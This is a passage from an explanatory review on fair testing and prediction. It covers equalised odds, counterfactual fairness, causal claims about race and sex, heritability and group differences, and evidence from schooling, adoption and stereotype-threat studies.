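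They defend the assumption partly on practical grounds. Test makers want to find a few bad questions that experts can rewrite or remove, which works only if most of the test is sound. That is a sensible way to run a review, but it isn't evidence against a bias that all the questions share. Wallin and Huang discuss another common rule, which makes the direct effects sum to zero, and conclude that the responses alone can't justify either rule. In this example, both rules select the second row.

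One could also assume that the groups are equally able, which picks the last row. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, named the opposing assumptions, and computer scientists still use the names. "What you see is what you get" means that measurements reflect the underlying qualities accurately, apart from small distortions. "We're all equal" means that the groups have similar underlying abilities for the task. Friedler and colleagues argue that nearly all methods for making algorithms fair depend on an unstated assumption of this kind. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains that people have to make an assumption because the underlying quality typically can't be measured.

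Both assumptions extend to grades. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) distinguishes the grade a student received from the grade the student should have received without discrimination. In the first account, received and deserved grades have the same gap between groups, and in the second, deserved grades have no gap. Both assumptions can also be false, as in the third row of the table, where half of each gap comes from ability and half from bias.

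### Hardt, Price and Srebro's two scenarios

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, found a similar problem for someone building a score rather than investigating one. They describe two scenarios in which group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution, but a different score seems fair in each. In one of their examples, which is about lending, the group, A, is 1 or −1, and the outcome, Y, is 1 if the borrower repays and −1 otherwise. In both scenarios the groups are equally large, and about 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay.

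*Scenario I* has the graph

X₁ ← A → Y → X₂.

X₁ is something closely tied to group, such as the languages spoken at home. In the numerical version, X₁ equals A. X₂ is a record of financial activity, which is related to group only through repayment. X₂ equals Y plus normally distributed noise. The most accurate score is A + X₂, which raises or lowers each person's score according to group. Hardt and colleagues say that this "seems to be 'profiling'", and that the intuitively fair score is X₂ alone.

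*Scenario II* has the graph

A → X₃ → Y.

X₃ is wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. Here the most accurate score is X₃ alone. It does not use group, so it does not seem directly discriminatory.

Data that list only group, score and repayment look the same in both scenarios, as two applicants show. The first belongs to group 1 and has a most accurate score of 1.5, which means a 95% chance of repaying. The second belongs to the other group and has a score of −0.5, which means a 27% chance. In Scenario I, both have the same financial record, 0.5, and the lender has added a point for the first applicant and subtracted a point for the second because of group. In Scenario II, the first applicant's wealth is 1.5 and the second's is −0.5.

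The older definitions of a fair test conflict on these scores. The most accurate score satisfies sufficiency, the counterpart of Cleary's definition, because people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group. It fails separation, which Hardt and colleagues call *equalised odds* and which is the counterpart of Darlington's product definition. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender must subtract A from the score. In Scenario I this removes the profiling and leaves the financial record. In Scenario II it deducts a point of wealth from the first applicant's score and adds one to the second's, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". Darlington's definition therefore seems appropriate in Scenario I and Cleary's in Scenario II, although the records are the same in both.

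Collecting the features as well would still not distinguish the two graphs. In the numerical version, X₃ equals X₁ + X₂, so a table containing all three fits both graphs. To tell them apart, we would need to know that one column represents wealth and another represents language.

Hunter and Schmidt would have recognised a weakness in Scenario I: later repayment cannot cause a financial record that exists before the loan. Hardt and colleagues present the graph as showing statistical dependence, but a causal reading needs Y to stand for something like a lasting tendency to repay. If actual repayment is only a noisy sign of that tendency, financial records will generally still differ between groups among people with the same repayment outcome, and the score that seemed fair will fail equalised odds.

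Hardt and colleagues call a criterion *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of group, score and outcome. They conclude that satisfying equalised odds, or any other oblivious criterion, does not conclusively prove fairness, and that violating equalised odds does not prove unfairness. They recommend using equalised odds to find possible problems, and say that resolving them is "ultimately impossible without substantial domain-specific investigation".

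Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) expressed the difference between the scenarios in causal terms in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They call a variable *resolving* if group influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is the choice of department at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. A score shows *unresolved discrimination* if group affects it along a path that no resolving variable blocks. If we accept wealth as a resolving variable, the most accurate score in Scenario II has no unresolved discrimination. In Scenario I, group affects the score through home language, which few people would accept as resolving. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion based on observed associations can generally distinguish these cases. Whether wealth *should*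 count as resolving is a moral judgement, which we could not settle even with a complete causal graph.

The word "generally" is needed because the data can reveal unresolved discrimination under suitable conditions, such as faithfulness, the assumption that relations among variables do not cancel exactly. Researchers who infer causes from data often make this assumption. The two graphs imply different patterns of independence among the variables and produce the same data only because some relations do cancel exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that we should expect cancellation when someone designs a score. For example, the most accurate score in Scenario I already includes all the information that group can add to the forecast, so group and repayment are independent among people with the same score.

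### Evidence from outside the records

Two accounts can fit the same records without being equally plausible. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees fits both a fever and a faulty thermometer, but a nurse who checked the thermometer that morning has good reason to think the patient has a fever.

If gaps on ten varied tests are all proportional to how strongly the tests reflect ability, it is hard to believe that ten unrelated biases happened to have the right sizes. Similarly, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt hold that if a trait repeatedly passes their test with different outcomes and treatments, this would be evidence, though not proof, that the trait is the real link. Such evidence would count heavily against separate biases but much less against a single influence on every test.

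Knowing how test makers wrote the questions also helps. *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Methods for Factorial Invariance with Latent Distribution Heterogeneity* gives an example similar to the SAT's basketball question. More women than men might get a verbal analogy wrong because it mentions Joe Montana, the American football quarterback. A test full of such questions would make a direct effect of group on scores much more plausible. An experiment could measure the effect by giving a random half of test takers a version with a name that everyone knows. If the gap between men and women is 12 percentage points on the original question and 4 on the new one, the name accounts for about 8 percentage points of the gap.

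Experiments can also change the conditions of a test without changing its questions. Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance* (Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen, 2005) treats it as a possible source of measurement bias and applies a statistical model for detecting such bias to three experiments. Random assignment makes the people in each condition equally able on average, so a difference in scores between conditions cannot come from ability.

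A negative result is less informative. If the gap stays the same when the test makers change the names or the instructions, those details did not cause it, but some other direct effect might have. An experiment on the test also would not show whether group directly affects grades, because grades depend on different examinations, taken later and marked by other people.

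## What can be known about the causes of group differences in scores

Scores and grades alone cannot show why two groups score differently. Other evidence can help, particularly on how scores respond to changes in schooling, homes or testing conditions. But "race caused the gap" could mean several things. For example, it could mean that an employer turned down an applicant's parents because of their race, or that a teacher expected less of the applicant because of the applicant's race. Some researchers deny that race and sex can be causes.

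### Race and sex as causes

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland compared three explanations of a student's good exam result: she is a woman, she studied, or her teacher coached her. He accepted coaching as a cause because an experimenter could give or withhold it. Being a woman is an attribute, and he argued that a student could not change it and remain the same student. The first explanation can therefore mean only that women did better than men on average. Studying is a difficult case because it is voluntary, so an experimenter can prevent it but cannot impose it.

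Besides excluding race and sex as causes, this rule casts doubt on the arrows from ability to scores and grades. Holland found it hard to see how scholastic achievement could be a treatment in an experiment. A follower of Holland would replace "ability raises grades" with a claim about something that changes ability, such as algebra lessons.

In this approach, race can still help us understand the effects of other causes, as Holland (2003) argued in *Causation and Race*. For example, extra reading time might raise scores by 40 points in one group and 10 in another. The extra time is the cause, and the size of its effect differs by group.

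The philosophers Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defended the opposite view in a 2014 commentary, "Race and Sex Are Causes". *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) cites them among those who hold that something can in principle be a cause even if we cannot manipulate it. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* likewise criticizes some fields for treating Holland's maxim, "no causation without manipulation", as dogma. An embryo's sex normally depends on which sex chromosome it receives from its father, so it makes sense to ask how a girl's life would have gone if she had received the other one. The question is very broad, though, because almost everything after conception might have been different.

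*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* says it would be "very strange" to deny that race or sex can be a cause. But numerical claims need more care. If someone says that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean, it is unclear whether they would also have had different parents or lived in another country. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, suggests that causal claims about a property nobody can manipulate are often unclear, and that clearer claims can often replace them.

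In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the machine learning criterion of that name. Their view is close to the Glymours', since they draw arrows from race to other variables and expect demographic attributes to share no common causes with the outcome. On that assumption, any association between race and the outcome is an effect of race.

That assumption is strong, because parents' race influences their child's race and may also influence the family's wealth and the child's schooling, which makes it a confounder. Kusner and colleagues recommend adding the mother's race to the list of protected attributes. This is consistent, but it changes the question, because the "effect of race" then includes the effects of how other people treated earlier generations.

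### Perceived race and components of race

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effect of *perceived* race. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can put a different name on a résumé and see whether the employer responds differently. Weinberger notes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that such experiments manipulate a signal of race, not race itself.

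Experiments that vary perceived race at random are a good way to study discrimination by someone who makes a decision, such as the marker of an essay. If experimenters put names on essays at random and markers gave the same essay lower marks under some names, perceived race would have affected the marks. Perceived race does not affect how a machine marks multiple-choice answers, but it could have affected the answers themselves through the way teachers treated the test takers years earlier. An experiment on marking would not reveal this.

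Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race in 2016 as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of features, such as skin colour and neighbourhood, that researchers can study separately. Suk and Lyu divide group membership similarly in their work on tests, splitting the status of "English-language learner" into knowledge of English vocabulary and comprehension of the English used in teaching. One of their examples is a 2019 New York algebra question that required students to know how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have. Poor vocabulary could keep a student from answering this question, while poor comprehension in class could keep the student from learning algebra.

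An experimenter could give a glossary to a random half of the students. If the glossary raised their scores, that would be evidence that vocabulary directly affects scores, and the experimenter would not have to imagine the students with a different first language. The experiment would not show how much algebra the students had missed in class.

### The constructivist criticism

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to all of this for a different reason. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experimenters can get around the practical difficulty of manipulating race in this way, but argues that the sketch, like the résumé experiments, reduces race to its outward signs.

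Kohler-Hausmann holds that slavery, segregation and unequal access to housing and jobs made the racial categories what they are. If so, signs of race influence how people interpret everything else about a person, and two candidates cannot differ only in race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar argument against causal graphs. People who use these graphs assume *modularity*, which means that the mechanism behind one arrow can be changed without changing the others. To show how this can fail, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask whether being Catholic causes a person to attend Sunday Mass. Individual Catholics can skip Mass, but Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, we could not assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing or had the same effects.

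They argue that sex and the choice of university department are related in this way. People think of mathematics as a male subject, and such associations are part of what sex means socially, so an arrow from sex to department misrepresents the relationship. Someone could say the same about race and schooling. If attending poorly funded schools is part of what being Black means in the United States, a comparison that holds schooling constant leaves out part of what it was meant to measure.

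*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) discusses Lily Hu's example of the practical difficulty. Jamal is a Black student with a GPA of 3.7 at a predominantly Black high school, and an analyst wants to know how an employer would have treated his white counterpart. If obstacles that white students do not face have lowered Jamal's grades, the counterpart should have a GPA above 3.7. But the analyst must decide how far above, which other facts about Jamal to change, and which effects of race are unfair.

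One reply, from *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), answers the technical objection about modularity by treating race as a high-level description of more specific features that someone could in principle change, much as "rush hour" describes the positions and speeds of many cars. A modeller has to state which features make up race and which are its effects, and people can still disagree about how to classify them.

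In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that a causal comparison need not hold everything else equal. A researcher studying how race affects a prosecutor's response to an arrest file could compare responses to a Black and a white person arrested in the same neighbourhood, or to a Black and a white person arrested in neighbourhoods typical of their groups. Both comparisons measure an effect on the prosecutor, but they answer different questions. In Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters preferred a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity in the usual way, but showed no preference when those traits were the same.

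Leavitt's effects are changes in how a decision-maker responds to a person or a file. They are useful for studying admissions officers and markers, but they do not explain why one group of test takers gives more correct answers than another.

Researchers studying scores can avoid much of this dispute by asking about specific causes. All of these positions allow the claim that an extra year of school raises scores. An arrow from group to ability can be shorthand for such causes and the history that made them unequal between groups. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* reaches a similar conclusion starting from constructivism. It argues that an estimated effect of race may help policy indirectly, by prompting a search for the mechanisms that produce a disparity.

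### Adjusting for family income and schooling

Researchers often adjust a gap in scores for family income and treat the remainder as the effect of race. This can mislead. In an invented example, group 1 averages 100 points more than group 0 on a test, and average family income is $90,000 in group 1 and $60,000 in group 0. Each extra $1,000 of family income raises a child's score by one point. Income then accounts for 30 points of the gap, and adjusting for it leaves 70.

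Income is a mediator here if group membership affects it. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* gives historical reasons to think that race does affect income in the United States. Slavery created a class structure based on race, and discrimination in wages, housing and lending has helped to maintain it. If race affects income, adjusting for income removes part of the effect of race. The remaining 70 points are only the part that does not operate through income, so a researcher who calls them "the effect of race" leaves out 30 points that discrimination may have produced.

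Even the 70 points are hard to recover if income also reflects something the researcher has not measured. Suppose that parents' education has the same average in both groups. Each extra standard deviation of education raises family income by $10,000 and the child's score by 20 points. Other causes, unrelated to education or group, produce an equal amount of variation in income within each group.

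A family with $75,000 is then $15,000 above the average for group 0 but $15,000 below the average for group 1. At that level, group 0 parents are likely to be better educated than group 1 parents, by about 1.5 standard deviations. This raises their children's scores by 30 points, which offsets part of the 70 points and leaves an adjusted gap of 40.

Errors in measuring income have the opposite effect. Suppose that parents' education plays no role, the researcher knows only one year's income, and half of the variation in that income within each group is temporary. The regression will then underestimate the effect of income by half.

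| Invented case | Points attributed to income | Points remaining |
|---|---|---|
| True effects | 30 | 70 |
| Parents' education left out | 60 | 40 |
| Temporary variation in income | 15 | 85 |

The psychologist Arthur Jensen used the term "sociologist's fallacy" for the assumption that any part of a score gap that disappears after adjusting for income must be due to the environment. Parents with more ability may earn more and also pass on genes that help their children on tests. His warning is fair, because parents' ability could play the same role as parents' education in the example. But it does not follow that the omitted factor is genetic, and the part of the gap that remains after the adjustment need not be genetic either.

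Adjusting for schooling creates another problem because pupils who do well tend to stay in school longer. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants to estimate the effect in each direction and found that education and intelligence affect each other by similar amounts. An analyst who compares people with equal schooling therefore holds constant something that is partly a result of ability.

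### Heritability within groups and differences between them

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that comes from genetic differences among its members. Animal and plant breeders used it from the 1930s to predict how traits such as milk yield would respond to selective breeding. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, one common error is to treat heritability as a fixed property of the trait.

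In 1969 Jensen estimated that the heritability of IQ was about 80%. He also called it a "not unreasonable hypothesis" that genetic factors were "strongly implicated" in the difference in average IQ between Black and white Americans. Feldman (2014) recounts in *Echoes of the Past* that Jensen inferred that educational programmes in communities with lower measured IQs could not succeed, and that geneticists and statisticians found errors in his data and methods. The inference would be wrong even if the heritability estimate were right, because a highly heritable problem can still be corrected, as glasses correct poor eyesight.

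The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied to Jensen with a thought experiment. Suppose a farmer takes handfuls from a sack of genetically varied seeds and sows them in two fields, one with uniformly good soil and the other with uniformly poor soil. The plants average 100 centimetres in the good soil and 80 in the poor soil. Within each field, all the variation in height is genetic, so heritability is 100%. But the soil causes the entire difference between the two averages, because both fields received the same mix of seeds.

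Jensen argued that high heritability makes an environmental explanation of a large gap implausible. If heritability is 80%, environmental differences account for 20% of the variation in IQ within a group, so their effects have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. For a gap of 15 points to be environmental, the groups' average environments would have to be more than two standard deviations apart. But this assumes that the gap has the same kinds of environmental cause as the variation within groups. In Lewontin's example, soil differs between the fields but does not vary within either one. Discrimination that affects nearly every member of a group could similarly lower the group's average score while adding little to the variation within it.

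John DeFries, a behavioural geneticist, considered Lewontin's example a special case. He proposed a formula for the heritability of a difference between groups:

h²(between) ≈ h²(within) × (1 − t)r / [(1 − r)t].

Here t is the share of all variation in the trait that lies between the groups, and r is the corresponding share of the genetic variation. For two groups of equal size whose averages are one standard deviation apart, t is 0.2. If heritability within the groups is 0.6, the formula gives 0 when r is 0, about 0.27 when r is 0.1, and 0.6 when r is 0.2. The result depends on r, and DeFries acknowledged that nobody can estimate r without controlling the environment.

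Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, show that for two groups the quantity can be written without any reference to heritability within them:

h²(between) = G² / (G + E)².

G is the average genetic difference and E is the average environmental difference. The table applies this to a gap of 15 IQ points. A plus sign means the difference favours the higher-scoring group.

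| Genetic difference (G) | Environmental difference (E) | Heritability between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15 | 0 |
| +5 | +10 | 0.11 |
| −5 | +20 | 0.11 |
| +20 | −5 | 1.78 |

The second and third rows have the same heritability, although the genetic difference favours a different group in each. In the last row the heritability is above 1, so it cannot be a share of the gap in the ordinary sense.

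In their reply, *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, John Fuerst and Russell Warne object that the title of Schraiber and Edge's article is misleading. They think heritability within groups can sometimes help, and in DeFries's formula it does help someone who already knows r. The formula does not conflict with Schraiber and Edge's narrower claim that heritability within groups provides no information about genetic differences between groups *on its own*.

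### The hereditarian position and the replies to it

Jensen and the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton argued in 2005 that genes account for about half of the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans, and perhaps more. They pointed out that the gap had lasted for decades and was larger on tests that reflect general ability more strongly. The larger gap on those tests is some evidence that the groups differ in the ability the tests measure, but it does not show what caused that difference.

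In *Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences*, Rushton and colleagues also used twins to estimate how heritable success was on each puzzle in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns. They then compared the estimates with differences between groups. Jelte Wicherts and Wendy Johnson objected in 2009 that the heritability of a right-or-wrong answer depends on the average ability of the people who take the test. Nearly everyone in one sample may solve a puzzle that only half of another sample solves. Wicherts and Johnson concluded that the results were artefacts and could not be used to infer the causes of group differences.

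Richard Nisbett and other psychologists replied to the hereditarian case in 2005 and again in a 2012 review. They cited a German study of children whose fathers were American soldiers, in which those with Black fathers and those with white fathers had nearly the same average IQ. This result is evidence against a large genetic difference, although nobody tested the fathers, and the army did not recruit a random sample of either group. Nisbett and colleagues also cited an estimate by William Dickens and James Flynn that the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans narrowed by 4 to 7 points between 1972 and 2002. Rushton and Jensen disagreed with Dickens and Flynn about which tests to include.

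Studies of ancestry have a problem similar to that of adjusting for income. If Black Americans with more European ancestry had higher scores, the cause could be genetic or environmental, because ancestry may also be correlated with skin colour, family wealth and how other people treat them. Schraiber and Edge show that such environmental differences can produce a correlation between ancestry and a trait.

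The weight of current evidence is against Jensen and Rushton. High heritability within groups does not support their conclusion, and nobody has identified genetic differences that explain the gap, while changes in the environment have produced large differences in scores. This does not show that the genetic contribution is zero, because measuring it would require the groups to have equal environments. But there is no good reason to assume that it is large or that it would favour a particular group.

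### Added years of schooling

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. They included three kinds of study, each designed to separate the effect of schooling on scores from the tendency of able pupils to stay in school. The average effects differ considerably, according to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*.

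| Comparison | Average age at later test | Effect of one year |
|---|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |
| Pupils affected and unaffected by a change in the length of compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 |
| People with the same earlier test score but different amounts of later education | 63 | 1.2 |

The cutoff date helps separate the effect of schooling from that of age because a child born a day before it may start school a year earlier than a child born a day after. Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen used this method in a 1989 study of more than 12,000 Israeli children and found that a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age. The method's larger average may come partly from the choice of tests, since almost half of its estimates used tests of subjects that schools teach directly, compared with less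 than a quarter of the estimates from the reforms.

One of the best examples of a policy change is a Norwegian reform that extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how researchers compared the military test results of more than 100,000 men from areas that had made the change and areas that had not. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each additional year of schooling.

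Many pupils would have stayed in school anyway, so the calculation divides the gain in scores by the average increase in schooling. If a reform added half a year of schooling on average (an invented figure) and raised average IQ by 1.85 points, the estimate would be 3.7 points per year. This assumes that the reform affected scores only by making people stay in school longer. If an area also hired better teachers that year, the estimate would include their effect.

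Matching people on earlier scores is less reliable because those scores contain error. Among people with the same score at age 12, those with more ability than the score suggests may be more likely to attend university. They would then do better on a later test even if university taught them nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* found that the estimated effect of higher education shrinks when the analysis allows for this error.

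The evidence from cutoff dates and reforms still strongly supports the claim that schooling raises test scores. It is less clear whether schooling raises a single general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* compared Scottish people's results at age 11 with their results at about 70. More education was associated with better performance on some tests, and the pattern fitted an improvement in particular skills better than an improvement in general ability.

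### Score gains between generations

Test makers set the average IQ at 100 using a sample of people from around the time the test is published. Flynn found that people who took both an old and a new test usually scored higher on the old one, because its average was based on an earlier generation. He estimated in 1984 that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Dutch military conscripts gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on the same set of Raven's puzzles.

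These changes are too fast for genetic change to be a plausible main cause. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found stronger evidence in data on more than 730,000 Norwegian conscripts. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later, and the same pattern appeared when they compared brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in the mix of families having children could not explain the trend.

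The gains weaken Jensen's argument about the size of environmental differences. Variation within each generation can be highly heritable even though a better environment has raised the average by 15 points or more.

A rise in test scores across generations does not necessarily mean an equal rise in ability. In 2004, Wicherts and colleagues found that several intelligence tests did not measure the same abilities in the same way across generations, a property called measurement invariance. People had gained more on some parts of the tests than an increase in the underlying abilities would predict. They may have become more familiar with certain kinds of question, or more willing to guess. Some analyses of the score gap between Black and white Americans, by contrast, have found little departure from measurement invariance, so that gap and the generational gains may have different causes.

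### Adoption

Adoption changes a child's home and often their school and neighbourhood as well. In 1989, Christiane Capron and Michel Duyme reported a small but informative French study of 38 adopted children, each with rich or poor biological parents and rich or poor adoptive parents. The table shows the children's average IQs.

| Biological parents | Poor adoptive parents | Rich adoptive parents |
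|---|---|---|
| Poor | 92 | 104 |
| Rich | 108 | 120 |

Children with rich adoptive parents scored about 12 points higher, whichever kind of biological parents they had. Children with rich biological parents scored about 16 points higher. This second difference could come from genes, but also from conditions during pregnancy or before the adoption.

In 2015, Kenneth Kendler and colleagues compared 436 pairs of full brothers in Sweden. In each pair, the biological parents had raised one brother and adoptive parents had raised the other. The adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher at about age 18. Comparing full brothers removes much of the genetic difference between families, although parents may have had particular reasons for keeping one child and giving up the other.

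Such studies show that homes affect scores within a population, but they do not explain a gap between racial groups. The Minnesota Transracial Adoption Study examined that gap more directly by following children adopted by white families. In their late teens, the average IQ was 89 for those with two Black biological parents, 99 for those with one Black and one white parent, and 106 for those with two white parents. Rushton and Jensen read this as evidence for a genetic cause. But the children with two Black parents had generally joined their families later and after more placements, and the follow-up included only about twenty of them.

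A 1986 study by Elsie Moore points the other way. The 23 Black and mixed-race children adopted by white middle-class families averaged 117, while the 23 adopted by Black middle-class families averaged 104. The children in both groups had Black ancestry, so race alone cannot explain the difference. But agencies did not place them at random, so the children may have differed before adoption.

Adoption by a white family also does not change how strangers and teachers perceive a Black child. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of separate elements, and adoption changes only some of them. If a score gap remained among children adopted at birth into similar homes, it could come from genes, conditions during pregnancy, or how other people treated the children.

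### Stereotype threat

If worry about confirming a stereotype lowers scores, part of a gap could arise during the test itself. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson tested this in 1995 by giving Black and white students at Stanford difficult verbal questions from the GRE. They told some students that the test would diagnose their intellectual ability, and others that it was a study of how people solve problems. Once results were adjusted for earlier SAT scores, Black students did worse than white students when told that the test was diagnostic, but about as well when told that it was a study of problem solving.

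Paul Sackett and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that this does not mean the gap disappears when the threat does, though people have often read it that way. The results had been adjusted for students' SAT scores. If white students had averaged 100 points more on the SAT, doing "equally well" after that adjustment would mean that the original difference was still there, at the size their SAT scores predicted. The experiment showed that a threat could widen a gap, but not that removing the threat would close one.

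Later research has made even that effect doubtful. When Paulette Flore and Wicherts combined studies of girls' mathematics scores in 2015, they found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, but also signs that researchers had left studies with no effect unpublished. Flore and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 2,064 Dutch secondary school pupils and found no effect on girls' scores. Andrea Stoevenbelt led many laboratories in repeating a 2005 American experiment, and they also found no effect.

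These replications concern women and mathematics, so they are less informative about race. Oren Shewach and colleagues reviewed a wider range of studies in 2019 and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations in conditions like those of a real admission test. That is 14 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and the effect was smaller after a correction for unpublished results. Stereotype threat is therefore unlikely to explain much of a large gap. The experiments vary what people hear just before a test, though, so they cannot rule out an effect of hearing a stereotype throughout childhood.

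### From an effect to a share of a gap

An estimated effect applies to the people whose circumstances changed. The Norwegian reform shows what extra schooling did for boys who would otherwise have left early, and they may have gained more or less than other pupils would have. The Swedish comparison shows the effect of adoption on boys whose parents gave them up. Applying either result to the gap between two groups in another country requires assuming that the effect would be the same there.

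Explaining a gap in scores also requires knowing how much the groups differ in the cause. Suppose two groups are 10 IQ points apart, group 0 has half a year less schooling on average, and each year of schooling raises scores by 2 points in both groups. The length of schooling then accounts for 1 point of the gap. If both groups attend for 12 years, it accounts for none, however much schooling raises scores. The schools may still differ in quality, but a study of how long people stay in school does not measure the effect of better teaching.

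Sometimes there is no single way to divide a gap in scores among its causes. Suppose a good school or a secure home alone raises scores by 2 points, but the two together raise them by 10, because children with secure homes get more out of good schools. Group 1 has both and group 0 has neither, so the gap is 10 points. Giving group 0 good schools would close the gap by 2 points, while taking good schools away from group 1 would close it by 8.

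## Counterfactual fairness and the law school example

Under counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a college removes every effect of group membership from its forecasts. It does not need to know how much of a gap in scores comes from schooling, homes or the test itself, which colleges rarely know.

### The definition

Suppose a college uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The prediction for an applicant is fair, in this sense, if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group, with everything not caused by group left unchanged. In symbols, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

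P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Here X is what the college has on file, such as a test score. U stands for background variables, which nobody records and which nothing else in the model causes. The arrow in A←a′ means that someone sets group to a′ by an intervention. Both sides describe the same kind of applicant, who actually belongs to group a and has the record x.

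A weaker rule would require only that the *average* prediction stay the same if everyone changed groups. Kusner and colleagues reject it because large effects on individuals could cancel out. If changing groups raised half of the predictions by 0.5 grade points and lowered the other half by 0.5, the average would not change.

The definition assumes that it makes sense to imagine an applicant with a different race or sex, which some researchers deny.

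### Three steps for one applicant

Judea Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. The running linear example can illustrate them. Two accounts fit its records equally well. In the *ability account*, the groups differ in ability and the test is unbiased. In the *bias account*, the groups are equally able and group directly affects both scores and grades:

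R = 0.32A + 0.733K + error

In this account, K is ability and is unrelated to group. Group 1 averages 532 on the test and group 0 averages 468. An applicant from group 0 scores 600.

1. *Abduction* uses the record to infer the background variables. The applicant scored 132 points above the average for group 0, so K and the error must have contributed 132 points between them. (For applicants like this one, about 79 of those points come from ability on average and 53 from luck.)
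2. *Action* changes the applicant's group from 0 to 1 in the equation, and leaves K and the error as they were.
3. *Prediction* calculates the result. The applicant would have scored 532 + 132 = 664.

A forecast based on the raw score is unfair because this applicant would score 600 in one group and 664 in the other. Subtracting the group average from the score makes the forecast fair, because the difference is 132 in either group.

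### Which predictors are counterfactually fair

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group does not affect, directly or indirectly. Changing an applicant's group in the model does not change those variables, so the forecast stays the same. Group affects the test score, but subtracting the group average from the score removes that effect and leaves only 0.733K + error.

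The college has to know an applicant's group to do this subtraction. Ignoring group can make a forecast less fair, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one race also tend to like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at car colour will overcharge members of that race. If the insurer's regression includes both colour and race, the coefficient on race cancels the effect of race on colour, leaving a measure of aggressive driving.

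Adding group to the regression is not enough if group also affects the outcome. In the linear example, the most accurate forecast of grades from score and group is

0.45 × (R − group average) + 0.24A,

in standard deviations above or below the average. The last term reflects the gap in average grades, so a counterfactually fair forecast has to leave it out. The table compares two applicants who both score 600.

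| | Applicant from group 1 | Applicant from group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus group average | 68 | 132 |
| Score had they belonged to the other group | 536 | 664 |
| Most accurate forecast of grades | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactually fair forecast | 0.31 | 0.59 |

The fair forecast ranks the applicant from group 0 first, although the applicant from group 1 will probably earn better grades. Kusner and colleagues accept such results. In one of their examples, prejudiced employers turn down members of one group, who then have less money and default on loans more often. Even a perfect prediction of who will default would be unfair by their criterion, because it would pass on the effect of the prejudice. They aim to predict the part of the outcome that group membership did not cause.

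### Three levels of assumption

Building such a predictor requires variables that group membership does not affect. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to get them, each relying on stronger assumptions than the last.

At Level 1, the analyst uses only recorded variables that group membership does not affect. The analyst must know which variables those are, but not how strongly any variable affects another. This approach is rarely practical with race or sex, because there may be few such variables or none.

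At Level 2, the analyst assumes that an unobserved variable, such as knowledge, helps cause the recorded variables, and estimates it from them. The estimate is uncertain, just as the 132 points could have come from ability or luck.

At Level 3, the analyst assumes that each recorded variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term, and treats the error terms as the fair information. The analyst can calculate these terms exactly from the records once the equations are known. In the linear example, the error term for the score is the full 132 points, including the part due to luck.

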